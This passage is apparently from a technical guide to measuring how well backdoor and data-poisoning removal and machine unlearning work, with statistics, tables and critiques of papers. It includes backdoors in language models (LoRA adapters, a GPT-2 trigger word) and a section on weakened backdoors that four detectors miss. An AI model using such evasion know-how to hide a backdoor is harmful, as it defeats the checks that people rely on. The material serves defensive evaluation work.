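A trigger success rate is an estimate from a limited number of inputs. If $p$ is the measured rate and $n$ the number of inputs, its standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. In the worked example, the repaired model's rate is 3 per cent, give or take 0.35 points. Its excess over the reference lies between about 1.6 and 2.4 points, so it is too large to be an accident of which images were in the test set.

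With 100 images instead of 9,000, the same rates would mean that the repaired model assigned three images to the target class and the reference assigned one. The approximation is poor for such small counts, but exact intervals run from 0.6 to 8.5 per cent for the repaired model and from almost zero to 5.4 per cent for the reference, so 100 images would be too few to show a difference between them. Even if a model assigned none of the 100 images to the target class, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

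Trigger success can vary between training runs, and using more test images doesn't reduce that variation. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks with five random seeds for each of four attacks. The trigger success rate varied by less than half a point for three of the attacks, including BadNets. For the fourth, WaNet, which slightly warps the image instead of adding a patch, it ranged from 63.6 to 99.8 per cent. A repaired WaNet network with a rate of 60 per cent could have started at 63.6 per cent, in which case the repair did almost nothing, or at 99.8 per cent, in which case it removed about two fifths of the effect. The rates before and after a repair must therefore come from the same network.

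Reference models vary too. For one pair of tissue types, Eggen and colleagues found that clean networks gave the target label to an average of 53 per cent of triggered images over ten seeds, with a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 30 points. The backdoored networks averaged 85 per cent, so the 32-point difference is very uncertain, however many images the test includes.

Small differences between single runs can even make a poisoned model look safer than a clean one. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a language model. An adapter trained without poison had a trigger success rate of 1.7 per cent, while one trained with three poisoned examples had a rate of zero.

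Averages over a few runs can mislead as well. In *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of defences for programs that detect network intrusions, the trigger success rate with one defence averaged 36 per cent over three runs and 48 per cent over six. On another data set, a large, statistically significant gap over three runs disappeared over six.

### The trouble with a fixed threshold

The meaning of a rule such as "below 10 per cent counts as removed" depends on the number of classes. Random guessing would produce the attacker's class 10 per cent of the time with ten classes, but only 2.3 per cent with the 43 classes of GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, and 0.5 per cent with the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. A repaired Tiny-ImageNet model with a trigger success rate of 9 per cent would pass, although it outputs the attacker's class 18 times as often as random guessing would.

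In a two-class problem, every mistake on a non-target input counts as trigger success, because the target class is the only wrong answer. A model with no backdoor would therefore fail the 10 per cent rule if it misclassified 15 per cent of the triggered inputs.

A low trigger success rate can also come from a poor classifier. In *When Does Trust Help?*, a system with no defence had a low rate on one data set for this reason.

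It is better to set the limit as an excess over the reference model and choose it before the test. The repair passes if the upper end of the confidence interval lies below the limit. In the worked example, the upper end is 2.4 points, so the repair would meet a limit of 3 points but not one of 2. The tester also needs limits for the loss of clean accuracy and corrected accuracy. The repair in the example would fail any sensible limit on corrected accuracy, because it falls 23 points short of the reference model.

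### Backdoors that start with a low success rate

In most published experiments, the backdoor works almost every time before the repair, but an attacker can choose a weaker one. Riaz and Yu (August 2026) studied a dishonest supplier who lowers a backdoor's success rate before handing over the model. They found that the rate can fall a long way while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changes.

A weak backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who chooses which inputs to submit. An attacker who supplied the model can keep a copy, try many triggered images on it in private and submit only those that produce the target label. At a success rate of 3 per cent, 270 of 9,000 images would work, and the attacker could succeed every time with those 270. The trigger success rate is an average over the tester's images, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed with selected ones.

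Riaz and Yu tested four well-known detection methods on image classifiers. All four flagged the strong backdoors and missed the weakened ones. One method, FreeEagle, looks for unusual links between classes inside the network and raises an alarm when its score exceeds 1 on CIFAR-10. The score was 2.511 for the strong backdoor and 0.219 for the weakened one. Another, DeBackdoor, searches for a trigger and scores how well the best one it finds works:

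| Data set | Clean model | Strong backdoor | Weakened backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| GTSRB | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

The weakened models score slightly higher than the clean ones on all three data sets, so some of the signal may remain, but it is too weak for the method to use. The search can also identify the wrong class. With one patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the attacker's class scored 0.92 in the strong model, the highest of the ten classes. In the weakened model it scored 0.15, while another class scored 0.40.

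These experiments tested detection, not removal, but they affect how much a scan can prove after a repair. An incomplete repair may leave a model much like one with a deliberately weakened backdoor. If the scanner then finds nothing, the backdoor may be gone, or it may just be too weak for the scanner to detect.

To look for a leftover effect, Riaz and Yu changed images step by step until the model gave the target label. On the weakened models, triggered images that did not already reach the target needed about 2 steps on average, while untriggered images on clean models needed about 30. Riaz and Yu take the difference as evidence that a bias towards the attacker's class remains. However, the comparison changed both the model and the images. Eggen and colleagues found that a trigger can push a clean model towards the target too, which could account for part of the difference. A fairer test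 would count the steps for the same triggered images on both models.

Riaz and Yu tested only image classifiers with up to 43 classes, and weakened the backdoors in only one way. They define a low rate as one below a preset threshold but don't give the threshold's value in the text, so it is unclear how weak a backdoor must be before the detectors fail.

Even so, the findings are a good reason to test removal methods on backdoors with a range of starting rates. Backdoors with low starting rates need more test inputs. If a trigger works on 1 per cent of inputs, a test with 100 images has a 37 per cent chance of finding no successes. A tester needs about 2,300 triggered inputs for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a rate of 2 per cent from a reference rate of 1 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

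The share of the effect left also becomes less precise. Suppose a backdoor succeeds 5 per cent of the time before repair and 2 per cent after, and the reference rate is 1 per cent. The share left is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 25 per cent. With 9,000 images, sampling error in the repaired and reference rates alone gives a range of about 16 to 34 per cent. A tester should therefore report all three rates along with the share.

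The trigger success rate can also miss a weak backdoor, because it counts only the label the model chooses. If the trigger raises the probability of the target class from 5 to 40 per cent but another class stays ahead, the rate doesn't change. A tester who can see the model's probabilities should record how much the trigger raises the target's probability on each image, and compare the average with the reference model's. This can expose a backdoor that rarely changes the final answer, though it can't show whether further training would bring a dormant one back.

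## Measuring targeted and general error

A targeted attack without a trigger may affect only one image, so each trained network yields only one yes-or-no result, and estimating a success rate takes many networks. For indiscriminate poisoning, a single network gives a fairly precise figure because every test image counts towards the result, but an average over all images can hide a serious error on a few of them.

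### Success rates without a trigger

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) describes the attack that has become the standard test case for targeted poisoning. In its example, an attacker wants a security system that classifies images of luggage to label one particular bag as safe, but can make only faint changes to a small part of the training data. The altered images keep their correct labels, and none of them shows the bag. The attacker computes the changes so that, during training, these images push the network's weights in roughly the same direction as a mislabelled picture of the bag would. The trained system then labels that bag as safe but otherwise works normally.

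For each experiment, Geiping and colleagues drew ten cases at random, each with its own target image and attacker's label. On CIFAR-10 they trained eight new networks per case. With $K$ cases and $R$ networks for each, the targeted success rate is

$$\frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathbf{1}[f_{k,r}(x_k)=a_k]$$

where $x_k$ is the target image in case $k$, $a_k$ is the label the attacker wants for it, and $f_{k,r}$ is the network from run $r$.

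When the attacker altered 1 per cent of the training images, by at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels, the success rate was 90 per cent for ResNet-18, a widely used image network. On ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs, altering 0.05 per cent of them by at most 8 levels gave a success rate of 80 per cent. The ImageNet figure is much less certain because those tests used only one network per case, and eight successes in ten give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 44 to 97 per cent.

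### Wrong in a different way

As with backdoors, a repaired network may stop giving a target the attacker's label but still misclassify it. Geiping and colleagues mention that a target usually loses its correct label before it takes on the attacker's, and a partial repair might leave it with neither label. The tester should therefore also report how often the network gives the target its true label.

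Pawelczyk and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the network gives the attacker's label. They count unlearning as successful only if the network misclassifies the targets about as often as a retrained network does. The second standard is stricter, and it rules out a repair that ruins the network.

Tests on clean networks also help in choosing the targets. If clean networks already give an image the attacker's label, the poison didn't cause the error and no repair can be expected to fix it.

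A tester who can see the network's ranking of labels should also record the rank of the attacker's label. Geiping and colleagues tried their attack five times on a commercial Google service that trains image classifiers. The attacker's label ranked first only once but was in the top five every time. The success rate of 20 per cent doesn't reflect the poison's effect on the other four models. Similarly, a repair that moves the attacker's label from first to second place reduces the success rate to zero but may remove little of the poison's effect.

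### How the test conditions change the result

Early papers on targeted poisoning reported high success rates, but each used its own test conditions. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced four attacks, two of them backdoors, as closely as they could, and got success rates between 69 and 92 per cent. They then changed the test conditions one at a time.

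Many of the rates fell sharply. When the training images were randomly flipped and cropped, as is routine, the rates for the two triggerless attacks fell from 92 to 51 per cent and from 88 to 19 per cent. The rate for one of the backdoor attacks fell from 69 to 18 per cent on ResNet-18, a more common design than the network in the original paper. Results also varied with the size of the data set, even when the attacker always poisoned 1 per cent of it, and with the pair of classes. The original papers on the two triggerless attacks had mostly tested a single pair, with 30 or 50 trials per experiment.

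Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a common benchmark with randomly drawn targets and, in most tests, 100 trials. One backdoor attack can be compared fairly directly between the benchmark and a repeat of the original experiment, because both used networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images. The attack succeeded 86 per cent of the time in the repeat and 1 per cent in the benchmark, which halved the permitted change to each pixel and used more common networks and training routines.

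*Witches' Brew* did better on this benchmark than the earlier attacks, but scored well below its own headline figure. Geiping and colleagues report success rates of 45 per cent on ResNet-18, 36 per cent on a similar network and 8 per cent on a less similar one. A later version of the benchmark paper gives an average of 26 per cent.

The attack can also be unreliable under conditions that look favourable to it. Pawelczyk and colleagues used the same pixel limit and type of network as in the 90 per cent result, and poisoned more of the data (1.5 per cent instead of 1). They tried 100 random targets, and the attack failed in 71.2 per cent of cases. It is unclear why their success rate was so much lower.

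If a tester averaged over all these targets, a repair that did nothing would leave a success rate of only 29 per cent, which could be mistaken for a partial repair. The tester should instead select the networks on which the attack worked, repair them and report how many targets changed.

This selection needs a control, because some attacks will have succeeded only narrowly, and any further training might restore the correct answer. The tester can continue training the same networks for the same length of time with the poison still in the data. If the targets recover just as often, their recovery can't be attributed to the unlearning method.

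### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose a repaired network has a probability $p$ of giving the attacker's label. The chance that $n$ independent networks all avoid it is $(1-p)^n$. The highest value of $p$ still compatible with that result, at one-sided 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without a success | Upper bound on the true rate |
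|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 99 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Bounding the rate at 3 per cent takes 99 runs, none of which may produce the attacker's label. Allowing one such result raises the number to 157. The tester has to fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the bound looks good will sometimes pass a bad repair by luck.

Such a test takes a lot of computation. If the attack succeeds in only 29 per cent of networks, a tester must train about 344 poisoned networks to get 99 worth repairing. With each repair limited to a tenth of a full training, the total is about 354 full trainings, not counting any reference models. Preparing the poison also takes time, about half an hour for ResNet-18 according to Pawelczyk and colleagues.

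The bound accounts only for what varies between runs. Repairing one poisoned network 99 times measures only the randomness in the repair. To measure how reliably a method fixes one particular target, the tester must also retrain the poisoned network before each repair. A claim about targeted poisoning in general requires tests on many different targets.

Several networks trained on the same target aren't fully independent runs, because some images are much easier to attack than others. In one of Geiping and colleagues' experiments, the success rate was 32.5 per cent over ten targets with eight networks each. Treating the 80 networks as independent would give a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Geiping and colleagues instead calculated it from the ten target averages and got 12.3 points, about what 15 independent runs would give.

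The same problem affects a result of zero. When none of 80 repaired networks gives the attacker's label, the upper bound is 4 per cent if the runs are independent. If the eight networks for each target always agree, there are effectively only ten observations and the bound is 26 per cent. For a fixed number of networks, it is therefore better to use more targets and fewer runs for each.

### When nobody knows the target

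All of this assumes the tester knows which images the attacker chose. In a real attack, the target may be a picture that only the attacker has, so it won't be in any test set. Even if it were, misclassifying it would barely change ordinary accuracy, since one wrong answer among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images changes accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

Testing a network on a picture similar to the target may not expose the attack. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target images horizontally, the success rate of one attack dropped from 92 to 7 per cent. A developer who suspects an attack on a certain bag and photographs it from another angle could therefore get the right answer from a network that is still poisoned. But an attack this fragile is also less useful against a physical object, because the object looks slightly different each time it is photographed.

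The developer may have to wait until someone notices a mistake. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start from a single affected input, which they regard as the minimum a defender can have. They estimate how strongly each training sample influenced the wrong answer, then repeat the estimate after randomly relabelling, blurring or rotating the input. Samples whose influence repeatedly falls sharply are probably poisoned. However, an attacker can choose several targets, so a correct answer on the one reported input doesn't show that the others are safe.

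### Accuracy recovery

Indiscriminate poisoning lowers ordinary test accuracy, so the tester can measure the harm without a list of targets. The tester can again calculate the share of the lost accuracy that a repair recovers. This share is negative if the repair lowers accuracy further, as some of the methods Pawelczyk and colleagues tested did. The table gives the share for their CIFAR-10 results after ten further epochs of training on the clean photographs.

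| Poisoned photographs | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair | Retrained network | Share recovered | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 81.67% | 87.71% | 89.24% | 80% | 1.53 points |
| 1,000 | 77.20% | 87.57% | 89.24% | 86% | 1.67 points |
| 1,250 | 69.62% | 86.69% | 89.24% | 87% | 2.55 points |

The repair recovers the largest share of lost accuracy in the third row, which has the most poison, because heavier poisoning leaves more accuracy to recover. The share alone can therefore make the repair look most effective there, even though that network has the largest remaining gap and makes the most errors. A report should give both figures, since the share shows how much of the damage the repair undid, but the gap is more useful for deciding whether to deploy the network.

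The poison in these tests was also unusually crude. Pawelczyk and colleagues let the attack change the photographs by any amount, because so few poisoned samples would do little harm if the changes were faint. They acknowledge that such an attack may be unrealistic. The results show whether a method can undo a large loss of accuracy, but a subtler attack might do a different kind of damage.

A repaired network could have the same average accuracy as the reference while making more mistakes on one class and fewer on another. Measuring accuracy for each class would reveal this, but not which wrong labels the network gives.

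### The interclass confusion test

Some poisoning makes a network confuse two particular classes. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, used such confusion to test unlearning. The tester picks two classes, such as cats and dogs, takes an equal number of training images from each and swaps their labels. After training a network on the altered data, the tester uses the unlearning method to remove the influence of the mislabelled images, then counts how often the network still confuses the two classes.

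If $S_A$ and $S_B$ are sets of images that truly belong to classes $A$ and $B$, the targeted error is

$$\frac{1}{|S_A|+|S_B|}\left(\sum_{x\in S_A}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=B]+\sum_{x\in S_B}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=A]\right)$$

Targeted error includes cats labelled as dogs but not cats labelled as frogs. With ten classes, a network that guesses at random has an ordinary error of 90 per cent and a targeted error of 10 per cent.

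The tester calculates this rate on the mislabelled training images, to see whether the network has memorised the false labels, and again on new images of the same classes, to see whether the confusion has spread beyond the training data. The two rates can differ. When Goel and colleagues used training techniques that limit memorisation, the original networks memorised far fewer false labels but still confused new images about as often.

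The test works only if the false labels are systematic. For comparison, Goel and colleagues gave the same number of randomly chosen images random wrong labels. After they retrained only the last layer, the random labels no longer had a detectable effect on new images, whereas the swapped labels still did. They used cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and maples and oaks in CIFAR-100 because similar classes made the hardest test.

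To pass, an unlearning method sometimes has to teach the network something new as well as remove the confusion caused by wrong labels. If half the cats and half the dogs have swapped labels, the labels contain no information about which is which, and the original network has little chance to learn the difference. A network retrained on the correctly labelled half can learn it, and the unlearning method has to match that network.

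Reports of targeted error should always include ordinary accuracy. In a related experiment, Goel and colleagues tested several methods for making a network forget one of five classes entirely, and measured how often the network still labelled new images of that class correctly. One method cut this rate from 97.3 to 21.6 per cent, but raised the error on the whole test set from 16.3 to 74.3 per cent. Random guessing would give 20 and 80 per cent respectively, so the method had mostly destroyed the network's ability to classify images.

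*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel et al.) later used the same test with corrected accuracy, which here means accuracy on all images of the two classes. A cat labelled as a frog counts as an error, so a damaged network can't score well. But corrected accuracy doesn't separate leftover confusion from general damage, so a tester who wants to know the cause of the errors also needs the targeted error.

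Clean networks also misclassify some cats as dogs, so a passing score has to be set relative to a reference model. Goel and colleagues did not specify a passing score for real data. They consider passing necessary but not sufficient for any method that claims to handle arbitrary deletions. In the later tests, one method removed a patch backdoor but failed completely on interclass confusion, so the two kinds of poison need separate tests.

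Mislabelling can happen even without an attacker, for instance when annotators misread their instructions. After a real incident, the developer may not know which classes to check, and overall accuracy is a poor guide when there are many classes. In CIFAR-100, two classes have 200 of the 10,000 test images, so getting half of them wrong would lower accuracy by at most one percentage point. The developer can compare the confusion between every pair of classes with that of a reference model, but 100 classes make 4,950 pairs. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 250 pairs would look suspicious by chance, so the developer needs a much stricter threshold or a second set of test images to check the pairs that stand out.

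## Measuring leftover influence with planted samples

Error rates reveal poison only when it changes a model's answers. To look for other traces, a tester can use marked samples, which must be planted before training starts. Pawelczyk and colleagues mark the samples with random noise, while Sommer and colleagues use private triggers. These audits can help a developer choose an unlearning method or a user check a deletion service, but nobody can add the marks to a model that an attacker has already poisoned.

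### Random noise as a mark

Pawelczyk and colleagues leave the labels of the marked samples correct, and keep both the clean version of each sample and the noise added to it. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the noise for one photograph is a list of 3,072 random numbers. Text has no pixels, so for a language model they add the noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. Only someone who controls the training code can do this, because a user who submits text has no access to the embeddings.

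After training, the tester takes the clean version $x_i$ of each marked sample, with its label $y_i$, and computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input:

$$g_i=\nabla_x L(f(x_i),y_i)$$

For a photograph, this is another list of 3,072 numbers. Each one shows how fast the loss would rise if the corresponding colour value increased slightly. The tester then compares the gradient with the recorded noise $\xi_i$:

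$$s_i=\frac{\langle g_i,\xi_i\rangle}{\varepsilon\,\lVert g_i\rVert}$$

The inner product $\langle g_i,\xi_i\rangle$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Dividing it by the noise's standard deviation $\varepsilon$ and the gradient's length $\lVert g_i\rVert$ puts all samples on the same scale.

### What a clean model would score

Suppose the model doesn't depend on the noise, because it never trained on the marked samples. The gradient is then a fixed list of numbers as far as the noise is concerned. Each noise value $\xi_{ij}$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\varepsilon^2$, so the product $g_{ij}\xi_{ij}$ is normal with mean 0 and variance $\varepsilon^2g_{ij}^2$. A sum of independent normal variables is also normal, and its variance is the sum of their variances:

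$$\langle g_i,\xi_i\rangle=\sum_j g_{ij}\xi_{ij}\sim N\Big(0,\ \varepsilon^2\sum_j g_{ij}^2\Big)=N\big(0,\ \varepsilon^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2\big)$$

Dividing by $\varepsilon\lVert g_i\rVert$ leaves a variance of 1, so $s_i$ follows the standard normal distribution $N(0,1)$ for any nonzero gradient. The tester therefore knows the exact distribution of a clean model's scores without having to train one, which is an advantage over the measures in the earlier sections.

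A model that did train on the marked samples should score differently. It never saw the clean photograph $x_i$, only the noisy version $x_i+\xi_i$, and training lowered its loss on that version. For small changes, the loss on the noisy version is roughly

$$L(f(x_i+\xi_i),y_i)\approx L(f(x_i),y_i)+\langle g_i,\xi_i\rangle$$

so training should tend to make the inner product negative. Pawelczyk and colleagues found such a shift in a ResNet-18 network after marking 750 CIFAR-10 photographs. With freshly drawn noise, which the network had never seen, the scores had a mean of 0.013 and a standard deviation of 1.014, close to the predicted 0 and 1. With the recorded noise, the mean was −0.346 and the standard deviation 0.997.

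Noisy gradient descent is an unlearning method that continues training on the remaining data and adds random noise to each weight update. Applying it moved the mean to −0.234, which removed about a third of the shift.

The paper's general formulas are written for a positive shift, but the shift in its plotted example is negative. A tester should find the sign of the shift using the model before unlearning and, if it is negative, reverse the sign of all the scores. In the rest of this section, $\mu$ is the size of the shift, given as a positive number.

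### From scores to a detection rate

To decide whether a single sample was in the training data, the tester compares its score with a cutoff. A cutoff of 2.326 gives a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, because 1 per cent of a standard normal distribution lies above it. If training shifted the scores by $\mu$, the share of marked samples above the cutoff, called the true-positive rate, is

$$\text{TPR}=1-\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR})-\mu\big)$$

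where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and FPR is the false-positive rate. For a shift of 0.3, the result is $1-\Phi(2.326-0.3)$, or about 2.1 per cent. The tester would thus identify only about one marked sample in 47, and a reader who saw just this figure might conclude that the noise had left almost no trace.

The mean of 750 independent scores, however, has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{750}\approx0.037$. A shift of 0.3 in that mean is about 8 standard errors from zero, which would almost never happen by chance.

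| Shift $\mu$ | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | Distance of the mean from zero, 750 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean model) | 1.0% | 0 standard errors |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 2.7 |
| 0.234 (after noisy gradient descent) | 1.8% | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.1% | 8.2 |
| 0.346 (before unlearning) | 2.4% | 9.5 |
| 1 | 9.2% | 27.4 |

The mean is also a better basis for a verdict than the number of samples above the cutoff. With a shift of 0.3, about 16 of the 750 samples would exceed the cutoff, which is only about 3 standard deviations above the 7.5 expected from a clean model. In one comparison by Pawelczyk and colleagues, noisy gradient descent lowered the true-positive rate to 1.5 per cent, or about 11 samples in 750. A clean model would have 11 or more above the cutoff about one time in seven, so a tester who only counted samples in a single model could miss the leftover influence.

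After perfect unlearning, a single score follows $N(0,1)$ and the mean of $m$ scores follows $N(0,1/m)$. A comment in the paper's pseudocode incorrectly gives $N(0,1)$ as the distribution of the mean, which would make a mean of −0.234 look unremarkable.

The score that Pawelczyk and colleagues propose is much better suited to judging whether a group of samples still influences a model than to judging any one sample. They present it as a measure of how much a model retains about individual samples, but with shifts of the size they found, one sample's score is weak evidence, because a shift of 0.3 is small compared with the ordinary spread of 1.

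Even for a group, a pass has limited precision. If the mean of 750 scores were exactly zero, the 95 per cent confidence interval would still extend about 0.07 either way. The original shift was 0.346, so the tester could not rule out that about a fifth of the influence remained. Narrowing the interval to 0.02 either way would take about 9,600 marked samples.

The tester should also check the spread of the scores after unlearning. Some methods work by raising the model's loss on the forget set, which could push scores past zero. If this happened for only some samples, the mean could be near zero even though the model still depended on the noise. A standard deviation well above 1 would be a warning sign.

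The signal should be stronger when the input has more values. If the gradient were a copy of the noise, the score would equal $\lVert\xi_i\rVert/\varepsilon$, which is about $\sqrt{d}$ for an input with $d$ values, or 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. The measured shift of 0.346 is less than a hundredth of that. When Pawelczyk and colleagues enlarged the photographs from 26 × 26 to 32 × 32 pixels, the score rose, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

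### Comparison with ordinary membership inference

Most evaluations of unlearning use membership inference instead. In the standard version, the tester computes the model's loss on a sample and guesses that the sample was in the training data if the loss is below a cutoff. Pawelczyk and colleagues ran both this test and the one with recorded noise on eight unlearning methods, setting the false-positive rate to 1 per cent in each. Most methods passed membership inference, but none passed the noise test. The true-positive rate on the noise test was 2.8 per cent before unlearning. Complete removal would have lowered it to 1 per cent, but for the six methods with detailed figures it was between 1.5 and 2.8 per cent afterwards.

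The methods looked good on the standard test because the test had almost no power. At low false-positive rates, it performed no better than guessing even on the original model, before any unlearning. A model that had forgotten nothing would therefore have passed, so measuring before unlearning is as necessary here as it is for backdoors.

The weakness is probably because loss depends on more than membership. A network may have a low loss on an easy photograph of a ship whether or not it trained on that photograph. Stronger membership tests account for this by training many extra models, called shadow models, to learn what loss to expect on a sample with and without training on it, which can take hundreds of training runs. With recorded noise, the tester already knows what to expect from a clean model, so one training run is enough. Creating and evaluating the noise took about half a minute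 for ResNet-18 and a minute for the language model GPT-2, compared with about a week for an indiscriminate poison.

The comparison gives the new test an advantage, however, because the testers planted the signal it looks for. The comparison shows that a simple loss cutoff is a poor check of unlearning, but not how well the stronger tests with shadow models would have done on the same networks.

### Planted backdoors as proof of deletion

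*Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* describes a check that needs only the model's answers, so ordinary customers of an online service, who have no access to gradients, can run it. Each participating user picks a trigger and a target label at random. After requesting deletion, the user counts how many new inputs with the trigger get the target label.

The count decides between two hypotheses: that the service has deleted the user's data from the training set, and that it has kept it. Let $q$ be the trigger success rate if the data is gone and $p$ the rate if it isn't. The user sends $n$ queries and concludes that the service kept the data if at least $c$ of them succeed. The probabilities of the two possible errors are

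$$\text{false accusation}=\sum_{k=c}^{n}\binom{n}{k}q^k(1-q)^{n-k}$$

$$\text{missed violation}=\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Suppose the trigger succeeds 10 per cent of the time after deletion and 90 per cent of the time without it. The user sends ten queries and accuses the service of keeping the data if five or more succeed. If the service is honest, the probability of exactly five successes is $252\times0.1^5\times0.9^5\approx0.15$ per cent, and including six or more raises the chance of a false accusation to about 0.16 per cent. A dishonest service escapes if at most four queries succeed, which happens about 0.015 per cent of the time. A higher threshold would make false accusations rarer but let more violations go undetected, while more queries can reduce both errors.

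The probability that a given accusation is wrong depends on how many services keep data they should have deleted, as well as on the rate of false accusations. If only one service in a hundred did so, about 14 per cent of the accusations in this example would be against honest services.

Users have to estimate $p$ and $q$ themselves. They can estimate $p$ by trying the trigger on the trained model before they request deletion, which also shows whether the trigger works. They can estimate $q$ by trying the trigger on the model before they contribute any data, or by trying a different random trigger later. Sommer and colleagues recommend measuring close to the deletion request, because a service that keeps training on new data may overwrite the trigger. Users also have to query anonymously, because the service could otherwise recognise them and answer from a model that leaves out only their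 data.

### Results with planted backdoors

Sommer and colleagues tested the check on four image datasets and one dataset of news articles. In the main experiments, 5 per cent of users took part. Each altered half of their samples by changing four pixels, spots or words, and later sent 30 queries. The threshold allowed a false-accusation rate of 0.1 per cent. The researchers also tested a service that kept the data but tried to remove backdoors with Neural Cleanse. This method reconstructs likely triggers, then trains the model further on correctly labelled images that contain them.

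| Data set | Trigger success, data deleted | Trigger success, data kept | Missed violations | Trigger success, data kept, with defence | Missed violations, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | 10.98% | 95.60% | 3 × 10⁻²² | 66.61% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| FEMNIST (digits grouped by writer) | 8.48% | 99.98% | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁷ | 71.03% | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.75% | 95.67% | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 75.90% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
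| ImageNet | 0.08% | 93.87% | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ | 85.16% | 2 × 10⁻²³ |
| AG News (text) | 26.49% | 95.64% | 7 × 10⁻¹² | not applicable | not applicable |

The planted triggers reduced accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary test images was 90.54 per cent with the triggers and 91.03 per cent without them. Neural Cleanse lowered the triggers' success rate but left it far above the rate for deleted data.

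Error rates as small as 10⁻⁷⁷ were calculated from average success rates rather than observed. The formula assumes that every user is average and every query is independent, but real users differ. A few users whose data had never been in the training set still had high trigger success, and would wrongly accuse an honest service. This probably happened because another user had chosen a similar trigger and the same target label.

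Sommer and colleagues also calculated how often these differences would leave a user with an unreliable test, meaning one with at least a 0.1 per cent chance of missing a violation. This happened to 3.8 per cent of single users on CIFAR-10 and 8.1 per cent on AG News. When two users combined their results, the figures fell to 0.1 and 1.3 per cent, and with three users to less than 0.001 and 0.04 per cent. These figures are a much more realistic guide to the check's reliability than those in the table, and a good reason for users to work together.

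Sommer and colleagues only simulated deletion in their experiments. To save computation, they left a fifth of the users out of training on most data sets and treated them as users whose data the service had deleted. On ImageNet, they used triggers the model had never seen. The results therefore show that the check can distinguish data a model trained on from data it didn't. Sommer and colleagues suggest also using the check to evaluate approximate unlearning methods, but they did not try this.

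An approximate method may leave trigger success somewhere between the two rates, which a yes-or-no test can miss. If unlearning lowered the rate from 90 to 30 per cent in the ten-query example, the model would pass 85 per cent of the time, even though the trigger would still work three times as often as on a model that had never seen it. Anyone evaluating an unlearning method should therefore estimate the rate from many more queries and compare it with $q$.

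### Harmless marks and harmful poison

Pawelczyk and colleagues did not find that methods that remove the noise also reliably remove harmful poison, which makes passing the noise test less reassuring. On CIFAR-10, further training on clean photographs recovered most of the accuracy lost to indiscriminate poisoning but left the true-positive rate for the recorded noise unchanged at 2.8 per cent. With GPT-2, noisy gradient descent and retraining only the last layers both reduced the trace of the noise but failed to remove a poison tied to a trigger word. The GPT-2 comparison is less clean because the model chose between two classes in the noise test but generated text in the poison test.

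The difference is plausible because each noisy photograph carries its own random pattern, unrelated to the others. The samples in a backdoor attack all teach the model the same rule, and those in a targeted attack all push the weights in a similar direction. An unlearning method could weaken thousands of unrelated traces without undoing one strong, shared effect. If traces of the noise remain, the model still depends on the marked samples, but that dependence may be harmless.

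The noise test also gives little information about whether the model still depends on the photographs themselves. A model could lose all dependence on the noise added to a picture of a ship and still retain information about the ship. This matters mainly when the data is being deleted for privacy.

### Whether a trigger can stand for the data that carries it

Critics have raised a similar objection to planted backdoors, mainly in research on federated learning, where a participant may ask to have everything it contributed removed. *Federated Unlearning* (2022) puts a trigger into one participant's data and treats a lower trigger success rate as better removal. *Class-wise Federated Unlearning* (2023) uses the same approach for data from one class. All but one of the methods it compares cut the average trigger success rate from 76.67 to 1.07 per cent, which looks like almost complete removal.

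Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, argue that such figures are poor evidence of forgetting, because backdoor features are "typically irrelevant to the unlearning dataset". A model can lose the link between four bright pixels and a label while keeping everything it learned from the rest of the picture. They also point out that much of what a model learns from one participant's data also appears in other participants' data, so a model retrained from scratch without that participant's data would still learn it. They think unlearning should remove only the memorised information that is unique to the deleted data.

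One method gives each deleted sample a memorisation score. The score is the probability that the original model classifies the sample correctly, minus the average probability for several models retrained without the deleted data. The method then groups the samples by score and compares the accuracy of the unlearned and retrained models within each group.

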